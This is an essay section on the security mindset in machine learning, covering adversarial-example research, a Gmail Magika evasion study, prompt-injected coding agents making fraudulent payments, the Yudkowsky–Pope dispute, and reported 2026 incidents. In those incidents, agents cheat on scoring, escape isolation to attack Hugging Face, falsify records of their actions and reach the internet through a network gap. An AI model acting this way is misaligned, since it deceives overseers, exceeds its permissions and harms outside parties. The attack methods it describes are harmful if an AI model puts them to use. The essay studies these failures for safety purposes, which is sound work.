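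### The attackers that researchers imagine

A defence is worth building only if somebody is likely to attack. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) criticised researchers for assuming an unrealistic attacker. In more than fifty papers on defences, the attacker received a random picture and could change it only very slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would face that restriction and couldn't find a compelling one. People who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match, for example, crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers notice the difference but don't mind.

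Researchers usually justified work on adversarial examples with the case of a stop sign whose subtle markings would make a self-driving car misread it. Gilmer and colleagues replied that knocking the sign over is much easier, needs no knowledge of machine learning, and works in any light. Signs also blow down in storms, so a car has to cope with a missing one anyway. A sign-reader that resisted tiny changes to the pixels but did worse on ordinary signs might well be a poor choice.

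The argument counts against one kind of defence, but it also means the car's designers have to plan for signs damaged by vandals or wind, as well as for experts who print images to fool the system. It is also a reason to design the car so that a missed sign doesn't cause a crash.

Later evidence has mostly supported what Gilmer and colleagues said about attackers' behavior. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) examined the logs of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages. The researchers looked through 4,600 of them before they had 100 that seemed designed to fool it. The tricks took little effort: 25 of the 100 pages altered the company's name in the logo, 23 blurred the logo and 20 cropped it.

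Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't prove how anyone made these pages. They could also have missed the best attacks, because they looked only at pages the detector had classified with low confidence, which left out any it got wrong with high confidence. Tricks that take little effort still work. In a 2021 competition they analysed, four teams got all ten test pages past all seven phishing detectors, and one of those teams was a single person who needed 12 days.

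They also describe how Facebook copes with spam even though its classifier can be fooled. The classifier that reads a post is the last of four layers. The earlier ones check whether a program is doing the posting, whether the account is genuine, and whether it behaves as ordinary users do. A trick that hides a naked body from the classifier doesn't make a fake account look real. When a post disappears, the spammer usually can't tell which layer caught it, so he learns little from each attempt.

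Companies' lack of interest is weaker evidence than attackers' habits. Apruzzese and colleagues summarise several surveys from 2020 to 2022 in which people who build these systems treated attacks on them as a low priority. Mink and colleagues (2023), in *"Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy"*, interviewed 21 data scientists and data engineers to find out why companies hadn't put defences in place. Their employers gave them little motivation or training and rewarded other work, and they couldn't assess their own risk. Some of these companies may well be right to do nothing, but their inaction doesn't show that the risk is small, because their teams couldn't assess it.

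### From a picture to a working car

Attacks that succeed in a laboratory may also fail against a finished product. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested this on four car models from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. They used publicly available models to prepare stickers for published attacks that hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs from sign-reading systems, then tried them on the cars' systems. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign, public model and car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers.

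Wang and colleagues think one reason is that once a car has read a sign, it stores the result until it has passed the sign. An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign therefore has to succeed every time the car checks for one. If the sticker works on 90 percent of checks and the car checks 20 times, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent, assuming the checks are independent. They aren't quite, because the sticker stays the same. When Wang and colleagues accounted for the stored results, some attacks that had seemed to work 50 to 90 percent of the time succeeded in at most 6.6 percent of cases, even when the attacker knew everything about the model.

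The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there, because he has to succeed only once. A fake that works on 10 percent of looks has about an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9^20) of registering at least once in 20 looks. The car's designers may not have considered that the memory makes this attack easier while making another harder.

Although the average success rate was low, some attacks worked every time on certain functions of certain cars. One of these had succeeded less than 20 percent of the time in its original tests. A vandal who wants to trick any passing car will usually fail, but one who targets a particular car may succeed. A low success rate across many products is therefore a poor reason for any one manufacturer to skip the test, even if it is a good reason not to panic.

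### Easier ways in

Bruce Schneier, whose essay popularised the security mindset, has warned against concentrating on the learned component. In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, which he wrote in 2020 and reposted in 2023, he considers a classifier that researchers had tricked into calling a plastic turtle a gun. An intruder could get the same result by breaking into the computer and swapping the labels for "turtle" and "gun". Similarly, mathematicians find weaknesses in ciphers, but most real attackers target the software that runs them.

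For a company with old, unpatched servers, this is good advice. But Schneier also notes that fooling a model means using it as intended, which is safer for the attacker than breaking into a network and may be easier to repeat on a large scale. He expected that attacks on the models wouldn't become normal, which has proved less accurate for language models. Anybody who can put text on a web page can try to give instructions to every agent that reads it, without breaking into anything.

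### Demands that only grow

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, objects to the logic of security advice more than to the burden it imposes. To say that a protective measure is necessary is to say that every system that will never be breached has it. Refuting this would take a system that lacks the measure and will never be breached. Nobody can ever identify one, because watching a system only shows that it hasn't been breached yet.

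Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble. That doesn't refute the advice to use a longer one, because a thief could still guess his. New attacks can therefore add to the list of measures everyone must take, but no observation can show that a measure is unnecessary.

Over time, the list can become impossible to follow. In slides on the same argument, *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), Herley calculates how much a person would have to memorise to follow two ordinary pieces of advice, to choose strong random passwords and never to reuse one. With 100 accounts and 40 bits per password, the total is 4,000 random bits, plus another 524 to match passwords to accounts, which is as hard as memorising 1,361 digits of pi.

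Schneier (2016), in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, mostly agreed, but answered that people can still estimate which measures give the most protection for their cost. Herley replied in the comments that he agreed and wanted more such estimates. He worried that someone can always defend a useless measure by imagining a determined enough attacker, even if no one has ever seen it help.

Another commenter, Clive Robinson, suggested shortening the list by defending against whole classes of attacks, since one such defence can replace several older, narrower ones. An office doesn't need a special drill for an aircraft hitting the building, for example, because the fire drill covers nearly everything its staff could do about one. Similarly, a program that stores passwords solves the password problem by removing the need to remember them, though its owner then has to protect the program.

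Herley's argument also doesn't apply to every demand. As Adam Shostack pointed out in the same comments, "this language prevents buffer overflows" is a claim that evidence can refute. So is "the arm stops even if the detector reports an empty floor", which an afternoon of testing with a dummy could disprove. Neither is a claim that the measure is necessary.

An engineer can assume that a component gives its worst answer, follow the consequences, and stop if the worst result is a loss the owner can accept. Nobody then has to list every possible attacker or buy another defence. For the canteen counter, this takes about a minute, because the worst result is a bad lunch. The method's weakness is that the engineer has to know everything that uses the count.

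### When other people build on the component

A year later, the factory's fire officer starts using the detector that counts people in the canteen to check whether the room is empty during a fire alarm. The detector hasn't changed, and nobody has told the people who approved it about this new use. But if it misses a man in a raincoat now, the fire crew may not go in to look for him.

Google trained a classifier called Magika to recognise file types, such as PDFs and spreadsheets. Mistaking one type for another is normally a nuisance at worst, but Gmail used Magika to help decide which specialised scanner should check an attachment for malware. If Magika misidentified a malicious PDF, the file could go to a scanner that wasn't looking for that kind of attack.

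Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues set out to cause that mistake, with Gmail's permission (*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, 2025). Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, from its beginning, middle and end. The researchers calculated which of those bytes affected the answer most and changed them one after another. When they ignored whether the file would still open, changing five bytes made Magika's answer wrong in about 90 percent of cases. When they changed only bytes that don't affect how a file works, such as comments, they needed 13 to reach 90 percent on seven common file types. They then sent a doctored malicious PDF through Gmail, and it arrived in a second account they controlled.

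Raff and colleagues think it is usually impractical for an attacker to have complete knowledge of a model. Here the researchers had it from the start, because Google had published Magika and Gmail was running the same version. But they also had to get past Gmail's other checks. They picked a PDF that popular virus scanners didn't recognise and removed ".pdf" from its name, which might stop some victims from opening it.

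The obvious defences had disappointing results. Retraining Magika from a different random starting point and keeping the new version secret reduced the success rate to 35 percent for an attacker who trained one imitation and changed ten bytes, but an attacker who trained more imitations did better. Adversarial training against changes of up to ten bytes lowered Magika's accuracy on normal files from 99 to 97 percent, and training against changes of up to 15 bytes lowered it to below 90 percent. Even the smaller loss is serious for a service that handles billions of emails.

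The defence that Gmail adopted uses a secret key and one round of a standard cipher to scramble a file's bytes before they reach the classifier. The engineers train a private version of Magika on scrambled files to recognise their types. An attacker without the key can't easily predict how changing a byte will affect the classifier's input. Even a well-equipped attacker then had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20 percent of the time, and the scrambling added less than a millionth of a second per file.

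Nasr and colleagues don't claim to have solved the general problem. Someone who stole the key or patiently tested a great many files could still fool the classifier. The researchers aimed only to make Magika strong enough that it would no longer be the easiest part of the system to attack. That is a sensible standard for an email filter, but it would not be enough for the arm, where even the weakest part has to be good enough to protect a worker.

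Owners can give language models new responsibilities even more easily, with a few clicks. If a model can only summarise, a hidden sentence on a web page that misleads it will result in a bad summary. The coding agents targeted in the licence-key fraud of 2026 could also make payments. Without that ability, their failure to recognise the criminals' page as fraudulent would have been a minor flaw.

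The criminals asked each victim for only three dollars, so they would need more than 330,000 victims to make a million. The payment method and the amount the criminals chose to ask for limited each victim's loss, and nothing in the model ruled out a larger sum. The agent's owner could have set a much lower limit with a prepaid card, or required a person to approve each new payee. CaMeL applies similar limits to everything an agent does. David C's advice to assume that an attacker can use all the model's tools is just as useful in an office as in a factory.

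### A test for ordinary systems

Whether a system is worth more than ordinary testing and patching depends on five questions.

- **What else relies on the component?** The answer should include people who look at its output, other programs that receive it, and any accounts or tools it can use. This comes first because it can change all the other answers.
- **Can somebody undo the harm?** A bank can refund a payment, but nobody can make a stranger forget a customer's medical records.
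- **What would an attacker gain?** He will compare it with the effort, and with easier ways of getting the same thing.
- **How many copies share the flaw?** A trick that earns three dollars is hardly worth inventing for one victim, but it may be for a million.
- **How soon would anybody notice?** A fault that customers report the same day does less harm than one that comes to light in the annual accounts.

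The answers about money can be combined. Write *N* for the number of copies, *λ* for the successful attacks on each copy per day, *T* for the days until somebody stops them, and *ℓ* for the loss from each attack that nobody can recover. The total loss is

*N* × *λ* × *T* × *ℓ*

Suppose a software company sells a chatbot that can issue refunds, and 400 shops install it. Someone discovers a sentence that makes it refund $30 to people who bought nothing, and each shop pays five of these refunds a day until it checks its accounts at the end of the month. Each shop loses $4,500, which it might put up with, but together they lose $1.8 million. If the chatbot sent each shop a daily list of refunds, and the shops read it, the loss would fall to $60,000 without improving the model. Only the software company can see the whole loss, so it should do this calculation before it sells the chatbot, and the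 shops should ask whether it has.

Applied to the examples in this section, the test gives quite different answers:

| Use | Answer that matters most | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the canteen queue | Nothing else relies on the count | A short trial, and repairs when somebody complains |
| Checking that the canteen is empty in a fire | A person could die | The full procedure for safety-critical systems |
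| Flagging card fraud | Thieves gain money, but the bank can refund it and soon finds out | Limits on each card, and a watch on total losses |
| Choosing a malware scanner | The scanners rely on it, and attackers could study a copy | A defence of its own, and other checks that don't depend on it |
| Letting an agent buy software | Hidden text can spend real money | A spending limit and approvals that the model can't change |

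If all five answers are reassuring, patching is probably enough, and the owner can spend the money on something else. If one answer is bad, the engineers know which loss to examine, and they can often make it acceptable with a cap, a delay or a daily report. Every part of the system doesn't necessarily need the treatment the arm received.

The answers can change even when the component doesn't, so somebody has to ask the questions again whenever it gets a new user or a new permission. A warning from the developers doesn't replace this review. Magika's developers had said openly that they hadn't designed it to withstand attacks, and Gmail still came to rely on it to help sort malware. The fire officer knows that she has started using the canteen count in an emergency, so she is the one who has to ask what happens when the count is wrong.

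## The dispute over applying the security mindset to how AI systems are trained

Nearly all the attackers described so far have been people outside the system, such as the worker with the jacket and the criminals with the licence key. Some researchers think a capable AI system can itself find and exploit flaws, including flaws in its own training and supervision. If they are right, engineers need the security mindset when they train the system as well as when they decide where to install it. Others think the comparison with security is misleading, because nobody is trying to make the training fail.

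### How a search for a high score finds flaws

Suppose the factory trains a planner to choose the arm's movements. The planner earns points for every part it delivers and loses points whenever the detector reports a person close to the moving arm. The score doesn't reward hurting anyone. But if the arm carries a steel plate in front of the camera, the detector reports an empty floor, and the planner can run the arm at full speed without losing points. Training involves trying many variations and keeping whatever scores well, so the planner may end up carrying plates that way, the same trick a saboteur could have used to blind the camera.

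Here the training program does the searching, but more capable systems also search while in use. A coding agent told to make a program pass its tests can repair the program, or it may find that changing the tests is easier.

A wide enough search can find solutions very far from what the designer intended. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber once suggested that rewarding an AI for finding shorter descriptions of what its sensors record would lead it to do science and make art. Such an AI could score far higher by building devices that send it long encrypted strings of zeros and then reveal the key. Each string looks random until the key arrives, after which it has a very short description.

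Yudkowsky concludes that engineers should never run a search that will hurt them if it finds anything. If the factory's engineers blocked every way of blinding the camera that they could think of and let the planner keep looking for others, the workers' safety would depend on the engineers having thought of them all. He would rather ask what the system would do if it suddenly gained unlimited power. If it would do harm, it is safe only as long as its makers are right that it is too weak to do so, and they should build something else. The planner fails this test because, with control of the camera, it would score best by showing the detector an empty floor.

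His own example is an AI that improves its abilities overnight while nobody is watching. When told that such a system was unlikely to gain power that fast, he answered that nobody should have to guess the speed. He said engineers should have the system measure its improvement and, if it exceeds a set amount, stop until a programmer has checked what happened.

For the same reason, he wants systems to take only approved actions. A list of forbidden actions covers only the dangers somebody has thought of, whereas a list of approved actions also blocks newly discovered tricks until an operator permits them. The operator still has to understand what she is approving. Seemingly harmless permission to "carry a plate from the conveyor to the press" also allows the system to carry the plate in front of the camera.

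One researcher, commenting on an early statement of these ideas, pointed out that they combine a prudent assumption with a much more speculative one. The prudent assumption is that a system built to maximise something may do so extremely well. The speculative one is that training a system to do anything impressive may produce a malicious superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human and hostile to people. He thought other problems were more urgent, because many proposed safety methods would fail for ordinary reasons, such as making AI a hundred times as expensive to run. He wanted to find methods that might work at all before examining them with the security mindset. The planner illustrates only the prudent assumption, and most of the dispute is about the speculative one.

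### Patching a flaw and relaxing

*Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (Pace, 2019) distinguishes between making a system useful and making it secure. Pace accepts that in most engineering, people who understand a thing better build it better, and a good bridge is one that stays up. He argues that AI research differs because its goal is to create optimisers more powerful than any that exist now. Unlike a flawed bridge, a flawed AI may search for more flaws and exploit them.

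He describes somebody who, when shown a flaw in an AI system, would "simply patch that particular problem then go back to relaxing". That person is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that nothing powerful will search for similar flaws. Without that assumption, the discovery ought to alarm them. Hotfixes to ordinary software can also leave the cause in place, but ordinary software doesn't search for other flaws.

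Pace's example of this attitude is a remark by Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, in a debate among AI researchers. LeCun said that designers would have to be "rather incompetent" not to have a way of adding terms to a system's objective when it behaved badly in some way they hadn't foreseen. For the planner, this would mean changing its score to something like

score = parts delivered − *a* × (people detected near the arm) − *b* × (seconds with the camera blocked)

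where *a* and *b* set the size of the penalties. If *b* is large enough, the planner stops holding plates in front of the camera. It may then learn to tilt polished parts so that they dazzle the camera, which doesn't count as blocking it. The engineers can add another term for that. This approach works if the tricks soon run out and each does little harm before anybody notices it.

It also requires the engineers to stay in control after something goes wrong. Pace compares an AI with a government computer, where a powerful intruder may already be inside and acting by the time anybody notices the flaw. But Pace thinks LeCun disagrees with people who worry about AI mainly because he believes nobody can usefully discuss how to make human-level AI safe before knowing how to build it.

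A commenter on the essay who appears to be Rohin Shah, the AI researcher whose remarks had prompted it, listed several ways that things might go well without perfect security. People might agree not to build the most powerful systems, or those systems might turn out not to pursue explicit goals. AI might also make people more capable, so that no system ever far surpasses them, or each generation of AI might help make the next one safe. Finally, "band-aid" fixes might be enough.

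He didn't like that last possibility because nobody had defined "band-aid", and he was confident that band-aids would fail under some definitions. He preferred to avoid creating a powerful adversary, which he thought would require a very low failure rate but not a defence against an intelligent attacker. But he noted that a random failure could produce an adversary, and that the failure would then be hard to correct. Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky also wants to avoid creating an adversary but thinks avoiding this is the difficult part.

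The first commenter hoped that AI would cause some failures short of catastrophe, so that people would learn what to look for. He acknowledged that this depends on AI improving gradually. If a system goes from harmless to uncontrollable in one step, there may be no minor failure to learn from.

### Pope's objections

In 2023, Quintin Pope, who researches AI alignment (how to make AI systems pursue what people want), argued in detail against the comparison with security. He took the danger seriously, putting the chance of disaster at about 5 percent, but thought Yudkowsky was far too pessimistic.

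Pope starts from the premise that most fields aren't like computer security. He points out that most people find the security mindset counterintuitive, and argues that if it were useful in many other fields, more of them would have learned it. This is a fair warning against applying the mindset to a new field without a reason, but the number of people who use a method is poor evidence of where it works. Aviation's rule that no single failure may be catastrophic has much in common with the security mindset, and it applies whether or not anyone attacks the aircraft. A critic also replied that the mindset mainly gets researchers into the habit of asking how a proposal might break, rather than predicting how hard a problem will be.

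Pope also argues that machine learning systems can still work after the kinds of changes that would ruin a cryptosystem. Adding the salt to a password after hashing instead of before makes the salt nearly useless. But engineers can often swap neighbouring layers of a neural network, or join parts of two different networks, and the result still works fairly well. Making a network larger usually improves it, whereas arbitrarily doubling the size of a rocket's fuel tank would make the rocket explode. Pope concludes that machine learning is strange and unlike other fields, and that people should distrust intuitions borrowed from them.

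These examples are good evidence that engineers don't have to get every detail right for a network to perform well on typical inputs, but they are much weaker evidence about the inputs it handles worst. The image classifiers whose accuracy fell from about 95 percent to zero under attack were neural networks too, as was KataGo.

Pope adds that the security mindset would be a terrible way to give children good values, and imagines a parenting book that promises provably correct goals. One reader with small children replied that he should look into childproofing. Parents who move the bleach to a high shelf don't have to predict which cupboards a toddler will learn to open. But childproofing only limits the harm a child can do and doesn't make the child kinder, so Pope's point about values still stands.

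### Whether 99 percent stays at 99 percent

Pope's most important premise is that training doesn't adapt against the engineer. A security measure that blocks 99 percent of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers learn to get round it. But if an alignment method produces an AI with acceptable values 99 percent of the time, it will go on doing so, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's numbers during training, won't change its tendencies to defeat the method. Pope considers that very close to a full solution.

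He is right about gradient descent, which is a calculation and has no stake in the result. If engineers repeat the same training under the same conditions, they should expect the same success rate. But the rate can change when they select among the results. Suppose, with invented figures, that one trained model in a hundred cheats on its tests and gets a higher score than any honest model. A company that trains a single model has a 1 percent chance of ending up with a cheat. If it trains 100 and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance is

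1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

even though no model is any likelier to cheat than before. Pope could fairly answer that the company should fix the tests so that cheating doesn't pay. That would solve the problem, as long as the company can recognise cheating.

Pope's 99 percent is the share of training runs that produce a good AI, and a single AI can run as thousands of copies. If each of 1,200 copies has an independent 1 percent chance of starting something harmful, the chance that none of them does is about six in a million. If the harm is permanent, a method that fails one time in a hundred may be far from good enough, especially if a failed system then resists correction.

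Pope doesn't think an AI has to withstand every possible attack. He argues that enough pain or hunger could make anyone act badly, yet we don't conclude that everyone has bad values. Good people try to avoid such situations, and an AI that knows its own weaknesses could do the same. When he wrote, users attacked OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, but the model itself did not steer ordinary conversations towards inputs that would make it break its rules.

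Pope concedes that a badly misaligned AI would be an intelligent adversary, and that the security mindset would then be appropriate. But he says the possibility of creating one in future doesn't make today's research adversarial. He and Yudkowsky both want to avoid creating a hostile AI, but Pope thinks this is much easier than Yudkowsky does.

In the comments, Pope said that researchers had made enormous progress in getting systems to learn what people mean. In one study he cited, a language model trained on little text learned superficial shortcuts from a small set of examples, while one trained on much more tended to learn the grammatical rule. A critic accepted that gradient descent is neutral but replied that engineers still need the security mindset to choose the training goal and data. If only a few of the possible choices produce a good AI, engineers have to ask how each could go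 wrong before training starts, because a bad choice may create an AI that works against them.

Pope advises against rewarding an AI for bad actions. Another reader objected that engineers can withhold rewards only for actions that come up in training, and an AI may later find a harmful action that never came up. So the two sides largely agree about how gradient descent works, but disagree about how many ways of training an AI produce a good one and whether engineers can tell whether they have chosen one of them.

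### What the 2026 incidents add

Pope wrote in 2023, when language models mostly answered questions. Companies now train agents that can work for hours or days, and the agents' behaviour has tested several of these premises.

METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, found that agents often exploit the way they are scored. According to a summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), at least 16 percent of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. This supports the claim that a search for a high score can find flaws without any human attacker. It doesn't show that the agents are hostile. It also fits Pope's view, since the summary attributes the cheating to training that rewards results instead of honest effort.

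The clearest case came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have attacked it mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many agents also looked into falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications.

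METR's three investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts, though they describe the tools as often unreliable. Their data also left out a small fraction of the activity. These limits make the exact figures less certain but hardly affect the main finding that hundreds of agents took part.

The attack doesn't contradict Pope's premise about training, because gradient descent still wasn't working against anybody. But it does show that his observation about ChatGPT no longer holds for AI systems in general. The trained agents looked for flaws themselves, without any user tricking them into attacking Hugging Face, which is close to the adversarial setting that Pope conceded was possible. The case also shows why a failure rate measured on one agent may be a poor guide to how a large group behaves. The agents shared what they learned, and some risked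 failing their own tasks to get information for the rest.

Yudkowsky's rule about searches fits the case well. Mistakes in the test gave many of the agents impossible tasks. An agent with an impossible task can pass only by cheating, so its search for a way to pass could only do harm if it found anything. OpenAI hadn't intended this, but the case shows how easily engineers can set up such a search by accident.

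Some details support Pope. The agents were trying to pass a test, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* doesn't describe any plan against humanity. At least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. If most of the trouble came from broken tasks and badly chosen rewards, better training data might prevent much of it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR called after the attack for independent investigations into whether specific training runs had reinforced such behaviour and whether the developer's countermeasures would address the root causes. Without those answers, nobody can say how much of the problem better training would solve.

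The attack was also the sort of failure the commenter on Pace's essay had hoped for, serious enough to teach people something but not catastrophic. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, was less comfortable relying on such lessons. Writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last.

### OpenAI's patches and its call for safety cases

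Shortly after the attack, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that a model built for long tasks had failed in ways the company's tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, improved the training and monitoring, and then restored access for a limited number of people. This way of learning from failure is roughly what LeCun had in mind, and it is evidence that a developer can notice unexpected behaviour in a capable system and respond before it does serious damage.

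Later events suggest that the next flaw may appear soon. In August OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to strengthen its research environments and have people test them for weaknesses, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It also delayed its largest planned training run until it had more evidence of alignment. On 20 September a model in training still found a gap in the network settings and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. As Pace would expect, fixing the known flaws did not stop a model from finding another. But the access was limited and OpenAI halted the work, so it could still correct the failure.

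OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest about what it had done and more inclined to go ahead without asking permission. This shows that developers can't assume a method's success rate will carry over from one model to the next, though it doesn't refute Pope's claim that the rate stays the same when nothing else changes. The tests did let OpenAI find the problem before the release.

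On 29 September OpenAI called on developers to write a safety case before they begin reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. Several senior managers should review the safety case, and each should be able to veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The affected run should pause automatically if nobody responds to a serious alert in time.

This is a new use for safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as arguments for deploying a system in a given context. The finished system doesn't exist before a training run, so the argument has to cover whatever training might produce. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI called such safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear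 power would be hard.

The detailed guidelines draw on both sides of the dispute. What OpenAI calls the first line of defence is for developers to clean up their training tasks and avoid rewarding models that exploit the scoring, which is close to Pope's advice. Other measures treat the model as a possible intruder. Developers should test the barriers around it by trying to break them, and keep records of its actions where it can't alter them.

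OpenAI also advises against letting automated graders see the reasoning that a model writes down as it works. This fits a warning in Pace's essay, which compares watching an AI with watching prisoners at work. If the guards watch one office and punish anyone they catch tunnelling there, the prisoners may start tunnelling in another. Similarly, a model that loses points for writing down a plan to cheat may learn to cheat without writing the plan down.

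The call for safety cases is weak evidence that Yudkowsky is right about how AI systems turn out, since OpenAI has plenty of reasons to promise more caution just after its agents broke into another firm. The call is better evidence of what OpenAI thinks it can rely on for now. In November, the company wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" during the research phase. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and surrounds them with several layers of protection.

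These precautions also have drawbacks. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it covered. It also expected staff to pause any flagged activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Like Yudkowsky's list of approved actions, this rule makes stopping the default when people aren't sure.

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have since proposed something even closer to his example of the AI that improves overnight. They want developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time their models are about to pass a set level of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand, which is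 a more pessimistic view than Pope's. They would set the levels mainly by how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that this measure is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements that come from reasoning step by step. A model could therefore become much more capable without triggering the check, unless the other tests detected the change.
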